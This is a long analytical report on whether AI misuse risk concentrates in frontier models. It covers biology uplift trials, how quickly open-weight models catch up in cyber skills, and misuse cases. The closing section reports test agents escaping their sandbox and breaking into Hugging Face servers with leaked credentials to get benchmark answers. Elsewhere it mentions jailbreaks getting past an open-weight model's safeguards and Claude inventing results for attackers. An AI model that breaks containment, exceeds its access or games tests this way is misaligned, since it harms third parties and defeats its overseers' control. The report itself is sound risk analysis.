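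- Many people used the models poorly. Four in ten never uploaded a picture of their work, for example. Heavier users did no better in the cell culture task, however, so simply asking more questions wasn't enough.

The work was easier than in real life in some ways, because the laboratory was fully equipped and the tasks were separate and partly simplified. But it was also harder because participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help. One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop AI. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

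Developers have mostly tested whether novices can write a plan, not whether they can do the laboratory work. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) found that only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, had reported a trial with human participants. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for obtaining a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or a version of Claude without safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic reported on a similar exercise in which five teams of non-experts used Mythos 5. The teams said the model had helped them moderately or a lot with most parts of the work, but every plan had critical gaps.

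Anthropic believes that its best models help novices more than its cheaper ones. As a precaution, it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it could significantly help people with basic technical training cause catastrophic harm. It judges that Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, gives limited help to people who otherwise couldn't cause such harm. But it hasn't published a trial in which novices used one model or the other, so the size of this difference is a matter of judgement.

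### Trained biologists

In April 2026, Anthropic ran a trial that compared people using different models, which a trial must do to measure frontier advantage. Biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or biodefense, had 16 hours to write a full laboratory protocol for a difficult but already published piece of virology. Six had only the internet, ten had Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would make the whole procedure fail.

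The Mythos Preview group made 4.3 of these critical mistakes on average, and the Opus 4.6 group made 6.6. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt in each group had two critical mistakes.

The chain formula gives a rough idea of what this gap could mean. The Mythos Preview group avoided 76% of the mistakes and the Opus 4.6 group 63%. If all 18 points were independent and equally hard, users would produce a protocol without critical mistakes about once in 140 attempts with Mythos Preview and once in 3,700 with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview users would succeed about 27 times as often, but they would still nearly always fail. Real mistakes are neither independent nor equally likely, so the true ratio could be very different. Anthropic points out that even a perfect protocol would be hard for experts to carry out.

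The measured gap is uncertain too. An earlier group of ten biologists averaged 5.6 mistakes with Opus 4.5, fewer than the group with the newer Opus 4.6. The earlier group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped. With groups this small, a difference of one mistake could easily be due to luck or conditions. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 mistakes in five attempts without a biologist, so the biologists seem to have added little to what it could write alone.

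Two later exercises tested whether a model can replace specialist knowledge. In the first, which Anthropic reported in June, six biologists each worked with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan, with help from Mythos 5, how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams that had one.

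Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the difference in knowledge. But if the two kinds of team were equally good, two non-specialist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five, so the result is also compatible with specialists being a little better. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team worked without it, so nobody measured the time saved.

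When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better. For instance, they noticed a conflict between two forms of resistance that the model hadn't mentioned. Even so, graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Together the exercises are decent evidence that a good general biologist with a frontier model can write a plan nearly as good as a specialist's. They don't show that a frontier model is necessary, because no team used a cheaper one.

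Experts who tried to misuse the models under controlled conditions noticed little progress during 2026. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, the same as Mythos Preview in April. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighboring fields. Those who tried both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model the same or lower. They complained that it was too optimistic, rarely had new ideas and seldom questioned a user's bad ones. Users who knew enough to challenge its mistakes tended to catch them, while others carried them forward.

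An outside review, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. But it notes that this conclusion relies on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten people, and that Anthropic disclosed no third-party check.

The results are stronger where the work is entirely on a computer. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports that Mythos Preview scored 82.6% on the 76 biological data analysis tasks that at least one of up to five experts had solved. The experts could not solve another 23 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Anthropic also says that its own protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, but this is a company's claim about its own product.

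### The enzyme discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted for editing genes. If an agent gets through as much in an hour as a person does, the search would have taken one researcher about ten years. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported in October that nobody yet knew what the system does.

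Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that Claude's reported discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Rodríguez Mestre didn't accuse the company of deliberate copying. He said it was more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

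How much the best model mattered here depends heavily on who chose where to look. If people pointed the agents to a promising place, their job was closer to scanning a large body of code for flaws, which cheap models can do fairly well. If the agents chose the place themselves, they showed the kind of scientific judgement that expert testers found lacking in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic didn't report a search by a cheaper model with the same guidance, so we can't tell how much the frontier model contributed. The agents also found the pattern in existing data, so somebody still has to run experiments to learn what it is good for.

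### Small design tools

Some of the most useful AI models in biology are specialized tools rather than chatbots. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks, which can save months of laboratory work. Training it took about 10²⁰ operations, which Pilz and colleagues put at roughly a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Later versions of AlphaFold used more, but still far less than today's leading general models.

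A program like this can be small because it learns one kind of problem from one kind of data. The best models for biology are therefore not always the best general models, and a rule that identifies risky models by the computing power used to train them could miss an important design tool. Small models are also easy to copy, so a lead in this area may depend more on good laboratory data than on money for computers.

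Design tools help experts most. They suggest which molecules are worth making, but someone has to ask a sensible question, make the molecule and test it. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial would probably have gained little from a better protein model, since most of their difficulties were in other parts of the work.

General models are starting to do some of this work themselves. Anthropic and the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics asked Mythos 5.1 to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell would still assemble. Gene therapies use such shells to deliver DNA. Using only its general knowledge, Mythos 5.1 did better than ESM-2, a small protein model that anyone can download. ESM-2 was a fairly weak comparison, because the test used it unmodified and an expert would normally adapt it to the problem first.

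In another test, Mythos 5.1 used a small set of measurements to infer how an RNA molecule's sequence affects its function, then designed better sequences. It matched the best of 57 people Dyno had tested since 2018. The outside reviewers estimate that those people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the result may understate the model's ability. Dyno had never published the sequences, so the model is unlikely to have memorized them.

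A general model can also run a specialised tool for someone who doesn't know how to. If that becomes reliable, novices may benefit from design tools that only experts can now use. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a newer system built for biology, as an example of software that makes fewer mistakes with sequences and protocols than the models in their trial.

### What slows the work down

A biologist needs the right materials and equipment, practical skill, and enough time to run the experiments. A model can advise on all of these, but it can't supply them.

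*Tacit skill* is knowledge that people find hard to put into words, such as how to recognise by eye that cells are unhealthy. People often cite it to explain why instructions alone don't make someone a biologist. The laboratory trial only partly supports this explanation. Growing cells depends heavily on tacit skill, yet more than half of the novices without models managed it, many more than the researchers had expected. The tasks that nearly everyone failed also involved choosing the right materials and planning many steps, where a more accurate model might help. So although novices gained little from the models of 2025, they may gain more from those of 2026.

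Waiting for laboratory work is harder to avoid. The graders estimated that writing a plan without AI would take about 72 working days on average. If the laboratory work then takes another 250, a model that cuts the planning to two days shortens the whole project by only 22%. Preventing one failed three-month experiment would save almost as much time, but that requires good judgement, which experts found to be the Mythos models' weakest area.

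### Results that outsiders can't check

Developers and test makers have good reasons to keep some of this research private. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, and a detailed account of a successful plan could help someone carry it out. But outsiders then see only an average score or a short summary, so they have to trust the graders.

Outside scientists can't easily test the best models either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model, but that Fable, the version open to everyone, has strong biology safeguards. Earlier, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* said that Fable 5 passed dual-use requests to the weaker Opus 5. Such requests roughly match the middle of the three classes in SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which covers questions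 that only verified researchers should be able to ask. Most of Anthropic's own trials used versions without these safeguards, so they show what the model can do rather than what an ordinary customer would get.

The biggest gap in the evidence is about laboratory work. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 trial at the same scale with 2026 models, and there seems to be no public trial of trained biologists working in the laboratory. The new models have changed the findings about written work, where downloadable models now beat experts and general biologists can nearly match specialists, but it is unknown whether they have changed anything in the laboratory.

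### The four questions in biology

A drug company's payoff depends partly on beating its rivals, because the first to find a treatment can patent it. A misuser doesn't have to outdo a rival in the same way. Defenders can use better models to develop treatments or detect outbreaks, but Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may strongly favor the attacker, in which case having a better model might not be enough to protect against misuse.

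**Are the steps chained?** Yes, and a mistake may not show until weeks later. This should favor the most reliable model.

**Is success cheap to check?** Checking is usually expensive because experiments can cost far more than the model does. When they do, a model whose plans work twice as often roughly halves the cost of each success, whatever the model's price. Running a cheap model many times works well for finding software flaws, but here it is a poor substitute for a better model. In a laboratory that can test thousands of designs at once, however, a small design tool can be very useful even if it is often wrong.

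**Does something other than intelligence set the pace?** Yes, for everyone, though a better model can reduce the number of experiments.

In theory, the best model should be most useful to people who can already do the laboratory work, and the trials so far are consistent with that. How this applies to misuse is less clear. A person working in secret has few colleagues to consult, so a model that replaces some of the advice colleagues would give could be more useful to that person than to a university team. But that person also can't ask anyone to check the model's advice.

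## How long do new abilities stay with the leading developers?

A frontier model gives its users an advantage only until other people can get an equally good one. In computer security, where the data are best, open-weight models have recently matched the best closed models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) about four to seven months after the closed ones came out. There is much less evidence for biology.

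### Why abilities spread

Pilz and colleagues explain the spread of abilities with a simple model. A developer invests an amount of money, i, in computing power for training. Hardware prices determine how many operations that buys, b = f_h(i). The efficiency of the training algorithms determines how well the finished model performs, p = f_a(b). Put together, p = f_a(f_h(i)). As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, the same investment produces a better model, which has two effects:

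- The *access effect*: a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it.
- The *performance effect*: a given budget buys more performance, so the leaders move further on.

Training costs can fall quickly. The cost of training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving about every six months.

Pilz and colleagues then follow an imaginary "Capability X", which a model gains once its performance passes a certain level. Large compute investors, the companies that spend heavily to advance the frontier, get it first. Secondary actors, which spend a fair amount but don't try to lead, get it next, and individuals and small research groups get it last. By then the large investors are well past X and may have found a Capability Y.

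Suppose a leading company spends $100 million to train the first model with a new ability, and the cost of training a model with that ability halves every six months. A company with $10 million can do the same after about 20 months, and a research group with $100,000 can after five years. But 20 months after the first model, the leading company can spend $100 million to train a model that would have cost $1 billion at the start.

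The basic version of the model assumes that budgets stay fixed, that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. But leading developers' budgets have grown a lot. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. These developers also publish less about their methods than they used to. Both changes should make the lag longer.

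Without the last assumption, the delay can be much shorter. If the company with $10 million releases its model's weights, the research group gets Capability X after 20 months instead of five years.

### The measured lag

AISI measures the lag by finding a closed model that performed about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026 it reported a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025.

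The short end of the new range comes from 70 narrow tasks that test skills such as finding flaws and breaking encryption. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind. The long end comes from The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled.

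We would expect a weaker model to fall further behind on longer tasks. If this pattern holds, the abilities for which having the best model matters most are also the slowest to spread. But AISI has only a few of these simulated networks and treats them as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked some security skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

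The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found a lag of about four months in security abilities. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was similar to Opus 4.6 in security, but that its overall abilities were closer to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older than GLM-5.2. On Epoch AI's general index of ability, open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. So there is no clear sign that security abilities spread more slowly than others.

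The narrowing since 2025 is less certain than the headline figures suggest, because the two ranges overlap and the newer one is based on two models. Still, it is surprising that the lag didn't grow as the leaders spent more. If training costs halve every six months, a developer four to seven months behind would need a budget about 45% to 65% as large as the leader's. We don't know what Z.ai spends, and the cost of training language models may halve in less than six months. Z.ai may also have learned from other developers' models, which would have reduced its costs.

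By the time an ability reaches an open-weight model, it is often cheaper to use. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, so about 45 tries with the DeepSeek model cost as much as one with Opus. These figures are based on advertised prices, and the cost of running the open-weight models on other hardware may differ.

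### Catching up with Mythos

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in security ability that AISI had seen. AISI had compared GLM-5.2 with older models, so it warned that the results couldn't show whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but withheld the weights for two weeks while it worked on safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, compared the model with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built a working browser exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily explain.

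In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this finding, since it competes with Z.ai and a dangerous open-weight rival supports its case for having restricted Mythos. But CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in security.

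Other results make the open-weight models look much further behind. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. A month earlier, CAISI and AISI had tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI put the lag in security at six to seven months. These estimates differ mostly because they measure different things.

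An ExploitBench score is normally the average share of the benchmark's 16 abilities that a model reaches, not the share of exploits it completes. Kimi K3's 32.2% equals about five of the 16. GPT-5.5, released in April, averaged 5.51 on the public leaderboard. If the two tests used similar conditions, Kimi K3 was only three or four months behind the leaders. Its score was 44 points below their average because they had improved so fast in the spring.

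The near tie in successful attempts doesn't show that GLM-5.3 can exploit as many different flaws. The 410 attempts are probably ten at each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, so a model could succeed 50 times by exploiting five flaws on every try or 25 flaws twice each. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 flaws at least once in earlier runs.

Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is longer mostly because of the date it counts from. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) bases the estimate on Epoch's index of security tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GLM-5.3's score as 160, between GPT-5.4 at 157 (released in March) and GPT-5.5 at 162 (April). It counts back from late October, two months after GLM-5.3's release. Counting from the release, as AISI would, gives a lag of four to five months.

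| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at about the same level | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow security tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| Simulated company network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 |
| Epoch's index of security tests | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 4 to 5 |
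| Successful attempts at browser exploits | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Just under 5 |

Defenders can use the time between releases to estimate roughly how long they have before an ability reaches everyone. Epoch's figure shows how old the best open-weight model's abilities are on a given day, so it grows until someone releases a better open-weight model and then drops.

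Neither method shows when an ability first existed. For example, Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview before partners received the model in April. A developer's own staff can use a new model before the public hears of it, so their head start is longer than the table shows, by an unknown amount.

Meanwhile, the leading developers have kept improving their models, as the performance effect predicts. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on Epoch's security index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. The gap was larger on ExploitGym. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 succeeded at 105 tasks within two hours, up from 29 for GLM-5.2. That is close to GPT-5.5's 120, but GPT-6 Cyber's reported score in November was equivalent to about 435.

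GLM-5.3 also has trouble with long attacks. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage scenarios, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, but still behind the leading closed ones.

### From a benchmark to a real browser

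Benchmarks can't show whether a small team could use an open-weight model against software that people rely on. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this in a closed environment for Epoch AI, in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. GLM-5.3, given only information that was public when each version came out, built Firefox exploits from fixes that users hadn't yet received.

The model compromised all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26. A user who loaded the attacker's page could have lost private files and saved passwords without clicking on anything else. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest success took 12 hours. None of the companies that hosted it blocked the work.

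The cost of about $1,000 per attack excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on experiments, early tests and a realistic environment for running the attacks. With this included, each of the six successes cost nearly $18,000. Over 100 attacks, the average would fall to about $2,000. An open-weight model may therefore be much more useful to an organised group than to someone who wants to attack once, unless somebody else shares their preparation.

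Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending on computing power. The researchers don't consider the failure strong evidence that Chrome can't be attacked this way, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also needed a second flaw, which nobody had published. The team reported it to Mozilla, which repaired it on October 27, so the next attempt should be harder.

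Anthropic's study of the same problem, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), came out less than five months earlier. (An N-day is a flaw that is already public but that some users haven't yet fixed.) Mythos Preview produced 8 exploits from 18 Firefox fixes, but these only had to attack the JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 had the harder task of getting through the whole browser, but it needed only one usable fix per release, so it could abandon the difficult ones. These differences make it hard to calculate an exact lag, but the two results fit with the four to seven months that AISI found.

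### Biology

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives the clearest comparison for biology, though a brief one. It reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on security and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it was given. The estimate of "a few months" is too vague to compare with the security figures, and it doesn't separate security from biology.

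The lag looks even shorter on the Virology Capabilities Test, where GLM-5.2 scored almost as well as Mythos Preview and came out about two months later. But the best scores on that test have levelled off, so the short lag is weak evidence of how quickly the next important ability will spread.

We also can't assume that a lag on written questions applies to laboratory work, where we don't yet know how much frontier models help. There is no lag for design tools that anyone can already download, such as ESM-2.

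These abilities could also spread differently from security abilities. Software can check an exploit in seconds, so a developer can let a model practise and reward it for each success. According to Axios, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 partly by letting it practise security tasks in controlled environments. A model can't practise laboratory work nearly as easily, because somebody has to run each experiment. Developers without good laboratory data may therefore take longer to catch up in experimental biology, although a company with a large automated laboratory could overcome this.

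### Copying, theft and filtering

A developer can save money through *distillation*, which means sending many requests to a stronger model and training its own model to produce similar answers. The follower then doesn't have to discover everything the leader did, which may help explain why the lag has stayed short while leaders' budgets have grown.

Axios reported that researchers suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 had been out for only about two months when GLM-5.2 appeared, which left little time to collect its answers and train on them, though Z.ai could have used them late in training.

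Distillation also can't easily explain how GLM-5.3 came so close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Only selected partners could use Mythos Preview, so Z.ai probably couldn't collect many of its answers. It could have copied from other strong models, but practice on tasks that software can check is a more natural explanation. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's security abilities grew faster than it expected, especially in the later stages of exploitation. If practice was the main cause, withholding the best models from the public will do less to slow the followers.

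Ideas also spread. Pilz and colleagues note that as leading companies publish less, improvements spread mainly when employees change jobs, information leaks, or two companies make the same discovery. Sometimes a leader gives its model away, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023.

Downloading a model is easier than running it. KIberblick puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 GB, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. But hosting companies rent out large open-weight models, so most users don't need their own hardware to run them. Someone who wants to hide what they are doing has more reason to run the model privately, so hardware costs may add to the lag for them.

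A developer can try to release a model without passing on a dangerous ability by filtering the training data, which aims to keep the model from learning certain things. Moonshot filtered the data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer model than the one CAISI and AISI tested. A model that has only learned to refuse still has the ability, and people with the weights can often remove the refusals.

We don't know how much dangerous material Moonshot's filter removed, how cheaply someone could teach it to the model again, or how good the model would have been without the filter. Ament and colleagues say early benchmark results suggest that K3.1 Pro may be better than GLM-5.3 at the kind of work they tested on Firefox. That wouldn't be surprising, since building exploits depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot would have had little reason to remove.

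Stealing a leading model's parameters could eliminate the lag for the thief. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, governments and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A thief with enough hardware could run the model immediately, perhaps before its developer had announced it, and could keep the theft secret. The lag figures are based on models that developers have announced or released, so they show when an ability becomes widely available, and a few people may have had it for months by then.

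## Does the risk of misuse gather around the best models?

Judging by the record so far, the risk of misuse is only partly concentrated in the best models. For the few months before open-weight models catch up, only the leading developers' models can do certain dangerous things well, so the worst harm one person could do probably depends on having one of them. But most of the misuse that developers have caught involved weaker models, often doing routine work such as writing messages or sorting stolen data.

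### The argument for concentration

Anyone who thinks that misuse gathers around frontier models has to accept four claims:

1. Some serious harms require tasks that a frontier model completes far more often than an ordinary one.
2. People who intend those harms can get the use of a frontier model.
3. Defenders can't use the same models to cancel out what attackers gain.
4. Those harms add up to more than the harms people can do with ordinary models.

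The first claim is well supported for exploits against well-defended software, but less so for expert work in biology. Criminals may not need such exploits, though. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe argues that no single task is holding back most of the criminal economy. An open-weight model that is fairly good at many tasks, and that criminals can run in private, could therefore change crime more than a restricted model that excels at one. Saxe founded the team that tested the hacking abilities of Meta's models and, according to ChinaTalk, recently co-founded a security company, so he has some commercial interest in there being an emergency.

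### The worst case and the total

A few people with a very capable model can do less harm in total than many people with a mediocre one, even if each of the few is much more dangerous. Expected harm is the number of users multiplied by the share who attempt harm, their chance of success and the damage from one success. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Who has the model | Users | Share who attempt harm | Chance of success | Damage from one success | Expected total |
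|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users of a frontier model | 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 100 units | 50 units |
| Anyone, with an open-weight model | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 10 units | 1,000 units |
| Anyone, with the frontier model | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 100 units | 50,000 units |

Users of the open-weight model do 20 times as much harm in total as users of the restricted frontier model, although the average user does only a fiftieth as much. A government that wants to reduce total harm should look at the open-weight model first, but one that mainly wants to prevent a single very bad event should look at the frontier model.

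As the bottom row shows, the restricted model does little harm in total because few people can use it. Opening it to everyone would multiply the expected harm by 1,000, so the low total is a poor reason to lift the restrictions.

The two kinds of risk also vary differently from year to year. About 100 attackers succeed with the open-weight model, so the damage will usually fall between 800 and 1,200 units. With the restricted model, there is a 61% chance that nobody succeeds and there is no damage. We could see several years without damage and still know little about how bad the first success might be.

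The result depends heavily on how much damage the worst case does. If one success with the frontier model did 2,000 units of damage instead of 100, the first two rows would be equal. A stolen customer database is not nearly that much worse than an ordinary fraud, but an engineered pandemic could be thousands of times worse.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly distinguishes harms that society can respond to as they appear from harms it must prevent in advance. Criminals who hack with open-weight models might do billions of dollars of damage, but people would see it happening and adapt. The blog's example of a harm that leaves no time to adapt is a takeover by a superintelligent AI. An engineered disease would probably be another, at least if it spread before anyone noticed.

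### Harms that need only an ordinary model

Fraud, impersonation and bulk phishing (fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) mostly require fluent text in large amounts. A better model might get more replies per message, but a fraudster with a weaker model can get as many replies by sending more messages. Fake streaming, in which someone uploads machine-made songs and has bots play them to collect royalties, doesn't require songs that people like.

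Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as about three in four of the people. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 invented personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio hired real people for video calls, which Claude couldn't do, and a small model from another developer suggested what those workers should type. Anthropic found the scheme much larger than a similar case the year before but saw no new techniques in it.

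Misuse that needs only ordinary abilities can still do severe harm. Several Chinese state bodies used Claude to translate, summarise and file information about dissidents and religious leaders. Someone else cloned a real activist's account and used it to talk to the activist's contacts inside Iran. In Mali, a single subscriber, probably a consultant, used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account.

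The cases in the report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None involved Fable or the Mythos models, except for one in which a rival developer tried to copy Claude's abilities. That looks like strong evidence against concentration, but there are three problems with it:

- Opus is hardly an ordinary model. Ramp, for instance, counts it as frontier.
- Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, and it chose to report the most notable cases.
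- Mythos is open only to selected users, and Fable has stronger safeguards than the other models, so misusers may have used what they could get instead of what they wanted.

One of the biology cases shows how this can happen. A researcher in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude spent weeks planning risky work on bird flu, though Anthropic doesn't claim that the researcher meant any harm. Safeguards on the stronger models confined the work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which gave mostly clerical help. The missing cases may therefore show that the safeguards work, rather than that misusers have no use for the best models.

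### Does a better model persuade more people?

Persuasion is harder to classify. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 models write messages about ten political issues, then tested the messages on nearly 26,000 people. The leading models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth their size or smaller. Their small advantage came largely from staying coherent and on topic, which the best models already did almost perfectly, so models seemed to be near a performance ceiling for single messages.

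A better model can use more of its ability in a conversation, because it has to answer objections. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and other colleagues tested 19 models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive and better instructions up to 27%, and the researchers expected such methods to matter more than size in the near future. The same methods made the models less accurate. Anyone with the skill can train an open-weight model this way, so a developer couldn't prevent this by restricting its largest model.

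Both studies tested models that are now old, and neither measured whether people later voted differently. A much stronger model might also persuade people in ways these models could not.

Propagandists seem to have more trouble finding an audience than finding arguments. Anthropic describes nine covert influence operations, most of which drew little or no real engagement. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites, apparently for paying clients, and hardly anyone responded. Anthropic stopped some operations before they could build a following, which makes them look weaker than they might have become. The ones that did reach many people relied on state broadcasters. For example, a Russian operation in the Central African Republic put its stories on a local radio station every day, and a better model would have added little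 to that.

### Misusers who gained from a leading model

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the clearest early case of a leading model doing an attacker's work. In September 2025 the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

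Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check whether stolen passwords worked. Nearly all the hacking tools were standard open-source programs. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that some security experts doubted the 80% to 90% figure, which outsiders cannot check.

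The group gained labour more than new techniques. A good model still helps with that, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes can work longer before a person has to step in. But nobody compared Claude with a cheaper model on the same targets, so the size of the frontier model's advantage is unknown. Any advantage also didn't last long. Within a year, Anthropic had found criminals, activists and spies working in much the same way, some of them with free software that handled most of the organising.

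Two of the 2026 cases come closer to the exploit-building that the best models excel at. In one, a group in China that included at least two undergraduates had Claude search network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock. One of the group's automated searches found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. In the other, a lone French-speaking activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets linked to European politics, sometimes through an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress.

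Both used models that were open to the public. Even so, Anthropic concluded that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. Most attackers got in through stolen passwords, well-known types of flaws, or systems that nobody had updated.

Some criminals seem to want more than the public models offer. One Russian-speaking thief tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in the process. Every attempt to reach the model failed. So at least one experienced criminal thought the newest model was worth a lot of trouble, though the thief may have planned to resell access rather than use it.

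### When the model is the intruder

All these cases began with a person who wanted to do something harmful. But in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without anyone asking them to.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was running security tests, including ExploitGym, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more experimental model that it didn't intend to release. It had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do at their best. The tests ran in an environment that was supposed to have no open connection to the internet, but on July 8 the agents began using an unknown flaw in an internal software service to get online.

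The agents worked out that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have answers to their test problems. To break in, they used Hugging Face users' login details that were already exposed online, along with flaws in the company's own systems. They ran code on 41 of its production servers between July 11 and 13, and also downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

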